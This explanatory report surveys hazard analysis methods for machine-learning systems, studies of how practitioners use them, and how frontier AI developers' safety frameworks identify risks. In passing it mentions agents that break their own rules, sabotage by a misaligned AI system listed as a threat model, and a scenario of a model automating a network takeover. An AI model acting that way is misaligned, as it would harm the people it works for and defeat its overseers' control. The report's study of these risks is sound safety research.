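# Hazard analysis for machine-learning systems, how widely it is used and how well it works

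## How hazard analysis works and what evidence about it would show

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before an accident happens. Engineers developed its main methods for missiles, spacecraft and process plants. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) traces fault tree analysis to Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, where engineers needed it for the Minuteman missile. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is much newer and grew out of work that the engineer Nancy Leveson began in 2004. Researchers and some companies now apply these methods to machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

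A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as an injury, a wrongful denial of benefits or a data breach. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material and the loss is deaths in a nearby city. The analysis starts with the release because the plant's engineers can control it, unlike the wind or the city's location.

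A failure mode is one way in which a component, function or process step can go wrong. Whether an event counts as a failure mode depends on which part of the system an engineer is responsible for. In an example from NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), "valve unable to open" is a failure mode for the engineer in charge of the valve, an effect for the engineer who built the actuator that moves it, and a cause for whoever is responsible for the fuel subsystem. Many failure modes never produce a hazard, and a hazard can arise even when every component meets its specification. Much of the disagreement between the methods is about how to handle hazards that arise without a component failure.

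An invented example, a car with automatic braking, will make the methods easier to compare. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a neural network, the detector, marks the pedestrians in each frame. A controller written in ordinary code decides when to brake and uses the same hydraulic brakes as the driver's pedal. The loss to be prevented is injury to anyone in or near the car. The two hazards are that the car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian in its path, and that it brakes hard for no reason with traffic close behind.

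### What testing and auditing leave out

Testing the detector means running it on labelled images and counting the pedestrians it misses. The result covers only the situations that somebody thought to collect, and it doesn't show what the car does after a miss. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) criticises developers for treating accuracy on a test set as the target when it is only a proxy for certain risks. Red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, is also closer to testing than to hazard analysis. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that most of it should be called boundary or stress testing.

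An audit compares a product, usually a finished one, with a set of criteria. Hazard analysis can begin while the product is still being designed, and it supplies some of the audit's criteria. Starting early matters because, as Rismani and colleagues note, people often recognise harms from machine learning only after they have happened, when fixing them is harder and costs more.

Tests and audits don't help much if their criteria describe only what the system is meant to do. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car with a system requirement to take the appropriate lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can meet the system requirement on every trip and still violate the safety requirement,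 which somebody has to think of before anyone can test for it.

### FMEA: one row for each way to fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. In the version that Rismani and colleagues describe, a team lists the functions of a component or the steps of a process, then the ways each can go wrong. For each failure mode the team writes down the effect, the cause and the existing controls, and scores these from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number. The team then recommends actions, starting with the highest numbers. One row for the invented brake might look like this:

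| Function | Failure mode | Effect (severity) | Cause (occurrence) | Control (detection) | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark pedestrians in the car's path | Pedestrian present, no mark | No brake command; car hits pedestrian (10) | Few night-time images in the training data (4) | Test on a stored set of night images (7) | 10 × 4 × 7 = 280 |

The detection score is easy to get backwards. A 10 has to mean that the controls are least likely to catch the problem, or a well-guarded failure would get the higher number. (Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way round.)

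Multiplying the scores can also rank a minor failure above a fatal one. A fatal failure mode that scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection comes to 40. A faulty warning chime with scores of 3, 5 and 4 comes to 60, so a team that worked strictly down the ranking would repair the chime first.

FMEA examines failures one at a time and, according to NASA, does not consider combinations of component faults. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) states that FMEA suits failures that follow a simple linear sequence but captures less as the dependencies between components increase.

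### Fault tree analysis: backwards from one event

A fault tree starts with a single unwanted event, called the top event, and works back to its causes. In NASA's eight steps, the analyst defines the objective, top event, scope, level of detail and ground rules, then builds the tree, evaluates it and interprets the result. While building the tree, the analyst traces each event only to its immediate causes before looking further back. If no water comes out of a tap, the analyst first asks whether the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and considers the water company much later.

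The top event needs a definite criterion. For the brake it could be "the car, at 40 km/h, does not stop for a pedestrian who has been in view for two seconds". A small tree under it:

- Car does not stop (OR)
  - C: the hydraulic brakes fail
  - Nobody commands the brakes in time (AND)
    - D: the driver does not brake in time
    - The automatic system sends no timely command (OR)
      - A: the detector misses the pedestrian
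      - B: the controller sends the command too late

The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, while an AND gate requires all of them. The analyst uses the gates to derive the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. Here they are {C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. The set {C} deserves attention first because the hydraulics have no backup.

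If the basic events are independent and rare enough, the probability of the top event is roughly P(C) + P(D) × (P(A) + P(B)). Suppose the driver brakes too late in one encounter out of 10 and the detector misses one pedestrian in 100. The pair {A, D} then contributes one in 1,000. But a dark street hides a pedestrian from both the driver and the camera, so the two failures are not independent. If the driver is late in half of the cases that the detector misses, the pair contributes one in 200, five times as much, although the tree is drawn the same way.

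The tree also leaves out the case where the car brakes for a shadow, which would need its own tree. NASA stresses that a fault tree covers only its top event and the causes the analyst considers realistic.

### STPA: who controls what

STPA treats an accident as a problem of control, with or without a broken part. Leveson and Thomas set out four steps. The analyst names the losses and the hazards, and then draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. In the example the driver supervises the brake controller, which commands the brakes, while camera images (by way of the detector) and wheel speed come back as feedback. The third step takes each control action and looks for contexts in which it would be unsafe. For the brake command there are four ways:

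- The controller does not brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- It brakes when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.
- It brakes too late after the pedestrian steps out.
- It releases the brakes before the car has stopped.

The last step is to work out why an unsafe control action would happen. The missing brake command, for example, could result from a rule the designers added to keep the car from braking at shadows. The controller waits until the detector has marked a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, which takes two thirds of a second at fifteen frames a second. In heavy rain the wiper, on its fast setting, passes the lens every half second and hides the pedestrian for one frame. The count goes back to zero each time, so it never reaches ten. The controller's process model, its internal record of the state of the world, remains at "no confirmed pedestrian",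 so the car does not brake.

In that loss scenario, the camera, detector, wiper and controller all meet their specifications. An FMEA team could have listed a one-frame gap as a failure mode, but would probably have rated its severity as low because the next frame normally corrects it.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a real accident that followed such a chain. A spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors reported a touchdown, and the computer recorded the craft as being on the ground and shut off the thrusters, causing a crash. Leveson and Thomas give the same account of the Mars Polar Lander, which was still 40 metres up when the thrusters shut off. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements did not include them.

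Leveson and Thomas also write that in every comparison up to 2018, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. They teach and promote the method, so the claim needs checking against other people's experiments, including several published comparisons on braking systems.

Another method that comes up often is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each part of a design and looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. Applying "late" to the detector's output, for example, would lead the team to discuss how old a frame may be before the controller should ignore it.

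The car safety standard ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in design. The team rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often the driving situation occurs and how well the people involved could control the event. These ratings determine how rigorous the later engineering must be.

### Why learned components make the search harder

FMEA begins with a list of what each part does. This list is easy to write for the hydraulic brakes, but nobody can point to the part of the detector that recognises legs or the part that handles rain, because training spreads these abilities over millions of numbers. Khlaaf writes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

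Analysts have mostly responded by drawing the whole network as one box. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. In all of them the smallest unit was an entire component, and only two modelled development as well as operation. A diagram of the car in operation can't show the cause in the FMEA row above, too few night-time images, because that problem arose during development.

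Qi and colleagues propose control loops for data preparation and training, and separate boxes for the layers of the network. The loops seem more useful than the boxes, because a box labelled "extracts features" does not identify which features and so gives an analyst little help.

Learned components can also fail without a fault, in the narrower software sense of the word that Khlaaf follows. In that sense, a fault is the trace of an error in the program, and a failure can follow when the running program reaches it. A detector can miss a man in a dark coat even though its code is correct and its training ran as planned, so there is no faulty line to repair. NASA uses "fault" more broadly and would include a relay that closes at the wrong moment because of a bad command, even though the relay itself works.

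This undermines the probability estimates more than the lists of what could go wrong. NASA's worked FMEA has two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Experience with the amplifier suggests that 90% of its failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier covers. Counting only the remaining failures cuts the estimated chance of system failure from two in 1,000 to two in 10,000. By contrast, a detector that misses a man once is likely to miss him again if he walks past in the same coat and the same light, and its overall miss rate depends on which streets the car drives.

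Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and fault trees, which engineers designed around random hardware failures, are unsuitable for AI systems. That seems too strong, because a team can fill in a useful FMEA row without a failure rate, provided nobody later reads the scores as measurements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) has since adapted FMEA to AI, with failure modes that can begin in data, tools and organisations as well as in the model. They include shortcut learning, where a model relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training, and concept drift, where the right answer for a given input changes over time.

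The brake in the invented example has a known use, but a general-purpose language model may draft letters for one customer and answer questions about drug doses for another. The definition of a hazard refers to the system's surroundings, which the analyst of such a model does not know.

Khlaaf calls risk assessment of such models intractable without an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work properly. She draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She proposes assessing each intended use separately. This makes each analysis possible, but the number of analyses grows with the number of uses, and the model's developer may not know all of them.

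### Four questions for the evidence

People who ask whether hazard analysis "works" may mean any of four questions, and a study that answers one can be useless for the others.

Interviews and published documents are evidence of whether a company does hazard analysis at all. They can show that the company has a procedure or that a file exists, but neither fact shows that the file is any good.

No one has a complete list of the true hazards, so researchers can't directly measure what share of them an analysis finds. They often use pooled recall instead, which is the share of all findings in a study that one method or team produced. If one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 10 in common, the pool holds 60 and the first team's recall is 67%. If a third team then adds 30 new hazards, the first team's recall drops to 44%, even though its analysis hasn't changed.

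Agreement between analysts can be measured by overlap, the share of all distinct hazards that two analyses both found. For the first two teams, it is 10 out of 60, or 17%. Low overlap would mean that the result depends heavily on who does the analysis. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas lists reducing this dependence as an aim of a new procedure for STPA's fourth step. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a formal version of that step makes the results more repeatable but requires more rules and takes longer to teach.

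Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured the time participants took separately from the number of different safety requirements they found. This separation is useful because a method can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

None of the four answers shows by itself that the system became safer, and neither does a long list of hazards. The list's length depends a good deal on how finely the analyst divides the hazards. "Detector misses a pedestrian" can be one entry, or a dozen if each kind of weather and clothing is listed separately. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping system-level hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, because gaps are harder to see in a long list.

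A list of hazards also has no effect until somebody acts on it. NASA tells its engineers that many fault tree analyses had no significant impact because the results simply went into a report, and warns that an FMEA is futile once it becomes mere form-filling.

Acting on the list can also create new hazards. In the invented car, the rule about ten frames in a row dealt with the entry "brakes for shadows" but created the wiper problem. A team counting closed entries would have recorded the rule as progress.

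## Interviews with machine-learning practitioners

Most of the evidence on why machine-learning teams do or don't search for hazards comes from interviews. Rismani and colleagues asked most directly about FMEA and STPA, interviewing 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants had assessed classifiers, recommendation systems, large language models and text-to-image models.

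Four of the study's authors listed candidates they knew of through networking, publications and conference talks, and interviewees then suggested others. Everyone's job had to involve the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven participants were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering. The sample was therefore not a cross-section of the industry, and much of the study's evidence about product teams comes from colleagues who review their work.

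Interviews usually lasted an hour and began with the participant's current practice. The interviewer then introduced FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and STPA, using a new surgical technique, alternating the order between interviews. Each introduction took about five minutes and was followed by about ten minutes of discussion. Participants talked through how they would apply the methods to a system they had assessed before, but nobody carried out an analysis.

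### What the participants did instead

The practitioners usually began by mapping harms. They read about related technologies, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through lists of questions their companies had written. Some used formal impact assessments. Many wanted to bring in the communities a system would affect, and did so when they had the resources.

Harm mapping is the practice closest to hazard analysis, and a few participants said that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) resembled it. An FMEA is finished when the team has worked through its list of functions, but harm mapping, as participants described it, has no defined end, so its coverage depends on who takes part and how long they have.

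Engineers and computer scientists also measured accuracy, as for any model, and then added checks for social harms, such as comparing results across groups of people. One engineer called these extra checks "bespoke for every project". Managers examined how a product team worked, including its documentation and how it evaluated models. Participants knew of no rigorous way to find social and ethical problems once a product was on the market, and relied on reports from users, journalists or outside auditors.

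Participants from four of the six companies described a formal ethics review team or programme, but reviewers there still adapted their methods to each case. Participants across the study did not share a definition of risk. Some took it to mean harm to users or society, some a breach of the company's AI principles, and a smaller number a violation of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, which is roughly the difference between a loss and a failure mode. The two groups misunderstood each other because they had no agreed words for this difference.

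Practitioners also disagreed about remedies. Engineers tended to propose filters or new training data, while ethicists and designers preferred changes to the interface, policies or user education. Some fixes would take months or years. There was no guideline for which ones could wait, so the product team decided based on its priorities and resources.

### The barriers they described

Companies rewarded product teams for launching and research teams for publishing, and a risk assessment could delay launches and publications. An ethics analyst said the work was "not revenue generating". A research scientist expected a product team to say that a proposed mitigation was nice but that nobody measured the team's performance that way.

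Some reviews were opt-in, which made adoption uneven. Teams in a hurry could choose not to request one, and those teams may well need it most.

Responsibility was often unclear because many teams shared the same components. One product manager gave the example of a dataset for adversarial testing, which several products might use. It was unclear whether the research team or the manager of each product should check that the data were representative. A team that assessed a component might also have no power to change it. Another manager described teams that set their own standard of fairness and worried about being liable if they got it wrong.

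Even people who wanted to do the work had little time for it. A research manager described having one month to build a test dataset, which meant thinking of every keyword that could make the model go wrong. Finding outside experts and explaining the project to them also took time. An ethicist said that without such experts, the team looked at a global product from an American perspective.

These barriers would slow down any method. Three others bear more directly on how FMEA and STPA work.

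A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA requires in its second step. This difficulty is an obstacle to using STPA, but it can also be read as an argument for the method, because if nobody can draw how the parts of a product interact, nobody is likely to have checked those interactions.

Participants also had trouble estimating likelihoods. A participant could regard a concern as serious and still not know whether it was 10% or 90% likely, which undermines FMEA's ranking. If a failure mode scores 8 for severity and 5 for detection, and the team can't choose between 2 and 9 for occurrence, the risk priority number is either 80 or 360. That could put the entry near the bottom or the top of the list. STPA avoids this problem because it has no likelihood score, although the team still has to decide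 what to fix first.

Participants also doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for a model with no defined use or with many uses, such as a large language model. Khlaaf objects to assessing general-purpose models for the same reason. Rismani and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that the results of either method may not hold in another context and that general-purpose systems need further study.

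### FMEA looked familiar and STPA did not

Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. Their reactions to the individual steps were more mixed.

| Step | What participants found useful | What they expected to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA: functions or steps | Listing a product's intended uses, or the stages from data collection to deployment | Dividing the model itself into functions |
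| FMEA: failure modes | They named examples easily, such as a chatbot that responds worse to postcodes in poorer areas | Knowing whether the list was complete |
| FMEA: effects | Spelling out whom a failure affects | Deciding how far to protect the company, the users or society |
| FMEA: causes and controls | Companies can change a design once they know the cause | Tracing the causes of social harms, which is still a research problem |
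| STPA: losses | Starting from people and what they stand to lose | Judging which values should count |
| STPA: control structure | Setting limits to the search | Placing the boundary, for example for ecological harm, and drawing the model itself |
| STPA: unsafe control actions | The four ways an action can be unsafe, which some matched to design choices | Doing it early enough to influence those choices |
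| STPA: loss scenarios | Little discussion, for lack of time | Knowing where to stop |

The main difference between FMEA and STPA was in how they treat context. Participants thought FMEA ignored the setting in which people use a system, so they wanted to combine it with knowledge of the social issues involved. STPA starts from stakeholders and includes them in its diagram, but an ethicist warned that such a diagram replaces social phenomena with proxies that will be inadequate.

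STPA also seemed like more work to participants. Many already knew a method like FMEA but found parts of STPA unfamiliar. A research scientist said that colleagues like to think in a line, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, and want to intervene at one of those points. A programme manager thought STPA would need more coordination between teams. Participants were interested in trying STPA only if they first saw concrete evidence that it worked.

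These findings are useful, but five minutes is only enough time to judge whether a method looks familiar, not whether it is workable. The impression that STPA is heavy might fade after a day of training or get worse after a week of real analysis. Participants hardly discussed loss scenarios, the step where an analyst would find a problem like the one with the wipers in the invented car. Nobody measured how many hours either method would take.

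The praise also needs some discounting, because the interviewer had just presented the methods. The practitioners had spent half an hour describing their lack of structure and would probably have welcomed any structure.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents a guideline that translates STPA for people who work on machine learning. Drawing the control structure becomes "mapping out system dynamics", and searching for unsafe control actions becomes "examining unsafe interactions". The researchers revised the wording after a pilot study. Simpler names should make the method easier to start, but they don't give a product team any more reason to delay a launch.

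### Eight people who were asked about hazard analysis

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic held eight exploratory 30-minute interviews. They asked participants how their organisations did hazard analysis, without presenting a particular method. Four participants worked in industry, including a safety lead at a large autonomous-vehicle company. Three were consultants, and one taught software engineering for AI.

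The researchers approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and expected more of them to agree than did. They suspected the subject was sensitive, because a company that knows about a risk may be liable for it. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance so that they could get approval to speak.

Only one of the eight interviewees mentioned a formal process that their company tracked, and even that company found it hard to keep the analysis up to date as the product changed. The interviewees said formal processes were mainly used in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets. One participant's company knew about specialised software but would not pay for it.

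The barriers overlap heavily with those Rismani and colleagues found. Time, incentives and the narrow range of people involved come up in both studies. One team left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Participants also found it hard to break a learned system into components and trace a problem to its source.

Two of the accounts carry more weight than first impressions because they describe attempts to use a method. One participant had developed a new form of hazard analysis and introduced it at a company. The company liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. A consultant described a client that had trouble training and supporting its staff in STPA. Both accounts are second-hand and short on detail, but they are consistent with the guesses of participants who had heard about STPA for only five minutes.

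Fear of liability is a more serious obstacle than the lack of a reward. Some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards, so that nobody could later say the organisation had known about them. Martelaro and colleagues also heard of a company that instead paid employees a bonus if a failure they had reported later occurred. This encouraged people to speak up, but an employee whose warning led to a repair would presumably have received no bonus.

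One consultant complained that some organisations did hazard analysis mainly to placate newer employees. An instructor who taught fault trees had seen no sign that students used them in their later work.

In slides from later in 2022, Martelaro and colleagues raised the count to 11 interviews and nine survey responses and found much the same themes. They also reported that where hazard analysis does happen, a mixed group brainstorms, then a smaller group, especially safety engineers, formalises the results and usually assigns severity. Teams typically put mitigations in place and check them late in development.

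### Later studies of developers themselves

Most participants in the 2022 interviews already cared about risk. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to study people who did not, in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing and interviewing people at one organisation, where a governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching.

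The data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One filled in the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. This supports what the ethics staff had told Rismani and colleagues about product teams. It also suggests that a better form would not have helped much, since the intended users saw no reason to use it.

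Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners. They advertised it as a study of model evaluation to avoid attracting only advocates of responsible AI, and most participants were not advocates. Each participant looked for fairness harms in a project of their own, first without help and then with two short stories that a language model wrote about harms the project might cause. One group got generic stories, and the other got "sticky" stories, which were meant to be concrete, severe and surprising.

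| Group | Minutes spent, without and with stories | Harms listed, without and with stories |
|---|---|---|
| Generic stories | 7.5 and 8.3 | 1.46 and 1.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 and 16.6 | 1.31 and 2.31 |

Without stories, developers listed on average fewer than one and a half harms for a system they knew well, and six of the 29 left the section blank. These figures show what developers do unaided better than the figures with stories do. The task covered only one fairness goal at a time, so it was much narrower than a hazard analysis. Still, asking developers to list harms on a blank form without prompts is a poor substitute for a method of finding them.

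The sticky stories clearly held people's attention, but it is less certain that they improved the search. Participants who read them also named more new categories of harm, but the researchers had used an earlier taxonomy both to design the stories and to classify the answers. Some of the gain may come from readers picking up categories that the stories had supplied.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, products in which a model uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal. All had some experience dealing with their product's risks. Nine said agents were too new for established practices or guidance, so they relied on their own judgement. One spoke of "zero resources available", although IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time.

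Of the 35 practitioners interviewed, 22 mentioned the engineering effort that controls would require as a reason for putting off work on risks. Fifteen mentioned limited ownership of the risks, often because another team had built the component, and nine mentioned time pressure. The interviews were loosely structured, so these numbers count only the people who raised each subject, and those who didn't mention time pressure may still have faced it.

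Developers also worried that controls would make the agent less useful (12) or behave inconsistently (17). Many controls relied on a language model to check the agent's work, which added another part that could fail. The ten-frame rule in the invented car also added such a part.

Each developer also drew a bow-tie diagram, which has a risk in the middle, its causes and preventive controls on one side, and its consequences and protective controls on the other. This shows that developers can do some structured analysis within an hour's interview. But each worked on a risk their team had already tried to reduce, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have found the risk.

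A comparison with the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of known risks, is more useful on that point. The developers' main concerns fell into ten kinds of risk from agents, and the catalogue did not fully cover three of them: agents that break their own rules, errors that accumulate over many steps, and delays that accumulate in the same way. Asking developers can evidently add to a ready-made list.

Lee and colleagues found that developers gave little attention to job losses and privacy, though the privacy finding is debatable, since 14 of the 35 developers raised leaks of personal or company information. When developers ranked risks, they looked mainly at effects on the product, such as poor task performance, lost users or trouble with regulators. In 2022, participants had asked whose losses an FMEA should count. Unless told otherwise, a team of these developers would probably score severity by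 the damage to its own product.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) showed organisations the hazards and proposed mitigations from an analysis of their own work, and recorded their comments. Participants could say whether a hazard was realistic or whether an existing safeguard dealt with it. The researchers classed remarks about cost, scheduling, the burden on candidates and fit with existing practice as barriers to adoption. Such comments are more informative than first impressions of a method, because people can object to a particular finding instead of to the general idea.

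### Reasons for reluctance, but no rate of use

None of these studies shows what share of machine-learning teams does hazard analysis. Four of six companies had ethics reviews, but the researchers reached those companies through their own contacts, and an ethics review need not include a hazard analysis. One formal process among eight interviewees is also a poor estimate, particularly because 29 of the 37 people approached did not take part.

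*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws the suitably cautious conclusion from Rismani and colleagues' work that FMEA and STPA could help in principle, but that it is unclear whether anyone has used them in practice. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) goes further and states that practitioners seldom take steps to anticipate hazards.

Rismani and colleagues chose to interview people who were paid to think about risk. If even they had no systematic method for doing so, their colleagues on teams that build ordinary software products probably had none either. This reasoning doesn't apply to cars or medical devices, where regulation gives companies a reason to analyse hazards and safety engineers, who are almost absent from these samples, do much of the analysis.

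Researchers could settle how widely hazard analysis is used by surveying practitioners, chosen without regard to their interest in safety, about what they did on their last project. Recent surveys were designed for other purposes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a questionnaire on how 44 respondents kept informed about AI risks and harms, 29 of whom had already been consulted for the same project. For *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people with recent AI experience drew their own process for assessing risks before they used a new tool. This is a better test than having people praise a process, but the researchers recruited through social media and university networks, and they counted having written prompts for a language model as experience.

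*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025) is a research plan and reports no results from its survey and interviews about practitioners' assumptions, although its abstract reads as if they had already taken place. The idea behind it is good. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, De Miguel Velázquez noticed that some practitioners worried about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias and overreliance, much as opposing camps in the media did. People who bring such assumptions to a blank template may fill it with the harms they have read about.

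De Miguel Velázquez plans to ask how personal experience, company norms and the media shape what practitioners regard as harm. Recruitment will be through networking and referrals, and will favour influential professionals who work on safety evaluations or responsible AI. The results could help explain why two teams list different hazards, but a sample chosen this way would not show how widely hazard analysis is used.

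## What leading AI developers document

Anyone can read what a company publishes, whereas interviews depend on who agrees to talk. The largest AI developers now publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 18 companies that had promised to publish one around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, of which 12 had done so. If any of the 12 used FMEA, fault trees, STPA, bow-tie diagrams or HAZOP to look for those risks, the framework would be a natural place to mention it.

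Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions none of the five. It commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, along with its criteria for choosing which "threat models" (specific ways an AI model might pose a threat) to assess. Four are compulsory: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by a misaligned AI system, and automated research that dramatically speeds up progress. The policy prescribes no method for identifying others. Its nearest link to safety engineering is a note that the 2024 version took inspiration from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

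The evidence on the other large developers is less direct. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, states that frontier companies do not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying and analysing hazards. Stelling and colleagues describe what the companies' frameworks contain instead. Neither study searched for methods by name, so an FMEA could still appear in one of the frameworks or in a system card, the report a company issues with a new model.

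| Company | Framework | What it offers on finding risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Criteria for choosing threat models, then an assessment of each; none of the five methods |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Criteria for which risks to track, such as being severe, measurable and new |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Four areas of risk, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
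| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome |
| Microsoft | Version that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 | Little; joint lowest score for risk identification |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon |

The dates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which listed the framework versions in force that November. Some of these companies have updated theirs since.

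### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a moderately detailed one. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two others checked all the scores for consistency.

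| | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft, Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. Falling short of that 47% is more damning for the typical company than falling short of a full score, because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and are deliberately ambitious, whereas a company could reach 47% using only what AI developers have already put in writing.

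A score of 16% measures how fully and firmly a document describes a process, not the share of its risks that a company finds. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the process is any good, so a detailed commitment to a poor hazard analysis would score well. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third overall.

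Most of the 12 companies monitor two to four areas of risk, chosen from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Few explain why they left others out. Cohere says it excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because the research on them lacks mature methods and often lacks clear threat models. But a poorly understood risk is a reason to do a hazard analysis before deciding what to exclude.

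The 12 companies score lowest on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, all between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 hint that red teaming might bring up something new, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". The criterion is mainly about open-ended red teaming, but Stelling and colleagues also looked for other methods companies might use instead, such as STPA, and found none. No company clearly commits to using its red teams' findings to update its account of how harm could happen.

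Stelling and colleagues call that account risk modelling, and it is the part of a framework closest to hazard analysis. Meta scores highest on it, at 41%. Its framework starts from a catastrophic outcome, describes a scenario that would produce it, and names the capabilities a model would need. One outcome is the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. In the scenario, the model breaks in, gains privileges and moves between machines to steal data or demand a ransom. The capability it would need is solving hacking challenges at a professional level.

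A fault tree for that takeover would also include the other conditions it requires, because a capable model is only one input to an AND gate. An attacker also has to get access to the model, get past its refusals and avoid detection by the company that runs it. Meta's example, as Stelling and colleagues reproduce it, goes from the outcome to the capability without these branches. That is enough to decide what to test, but it doesn't show which safeguard the outcome depends on.

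xAI comes second with 31%. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless call its five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the leading practice in the industry, and the only published risk model in any framework. The remaining companies score between 4% and 29%.

NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, the same form as FMEA's risk priority number, but does not seem to connect the formula to any risk scenario. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms in words, from low to very high, but does not rate scenarios. No company publishes such ratings for its risk models.

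### Grades for what companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' behaviour as well as their promises. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, including survey responses from five of the companies. The panel decided how to weigh the evidence, and the published grades are averages.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
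|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |

The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) all failed on risk assessment. Microsoft is not in the index.

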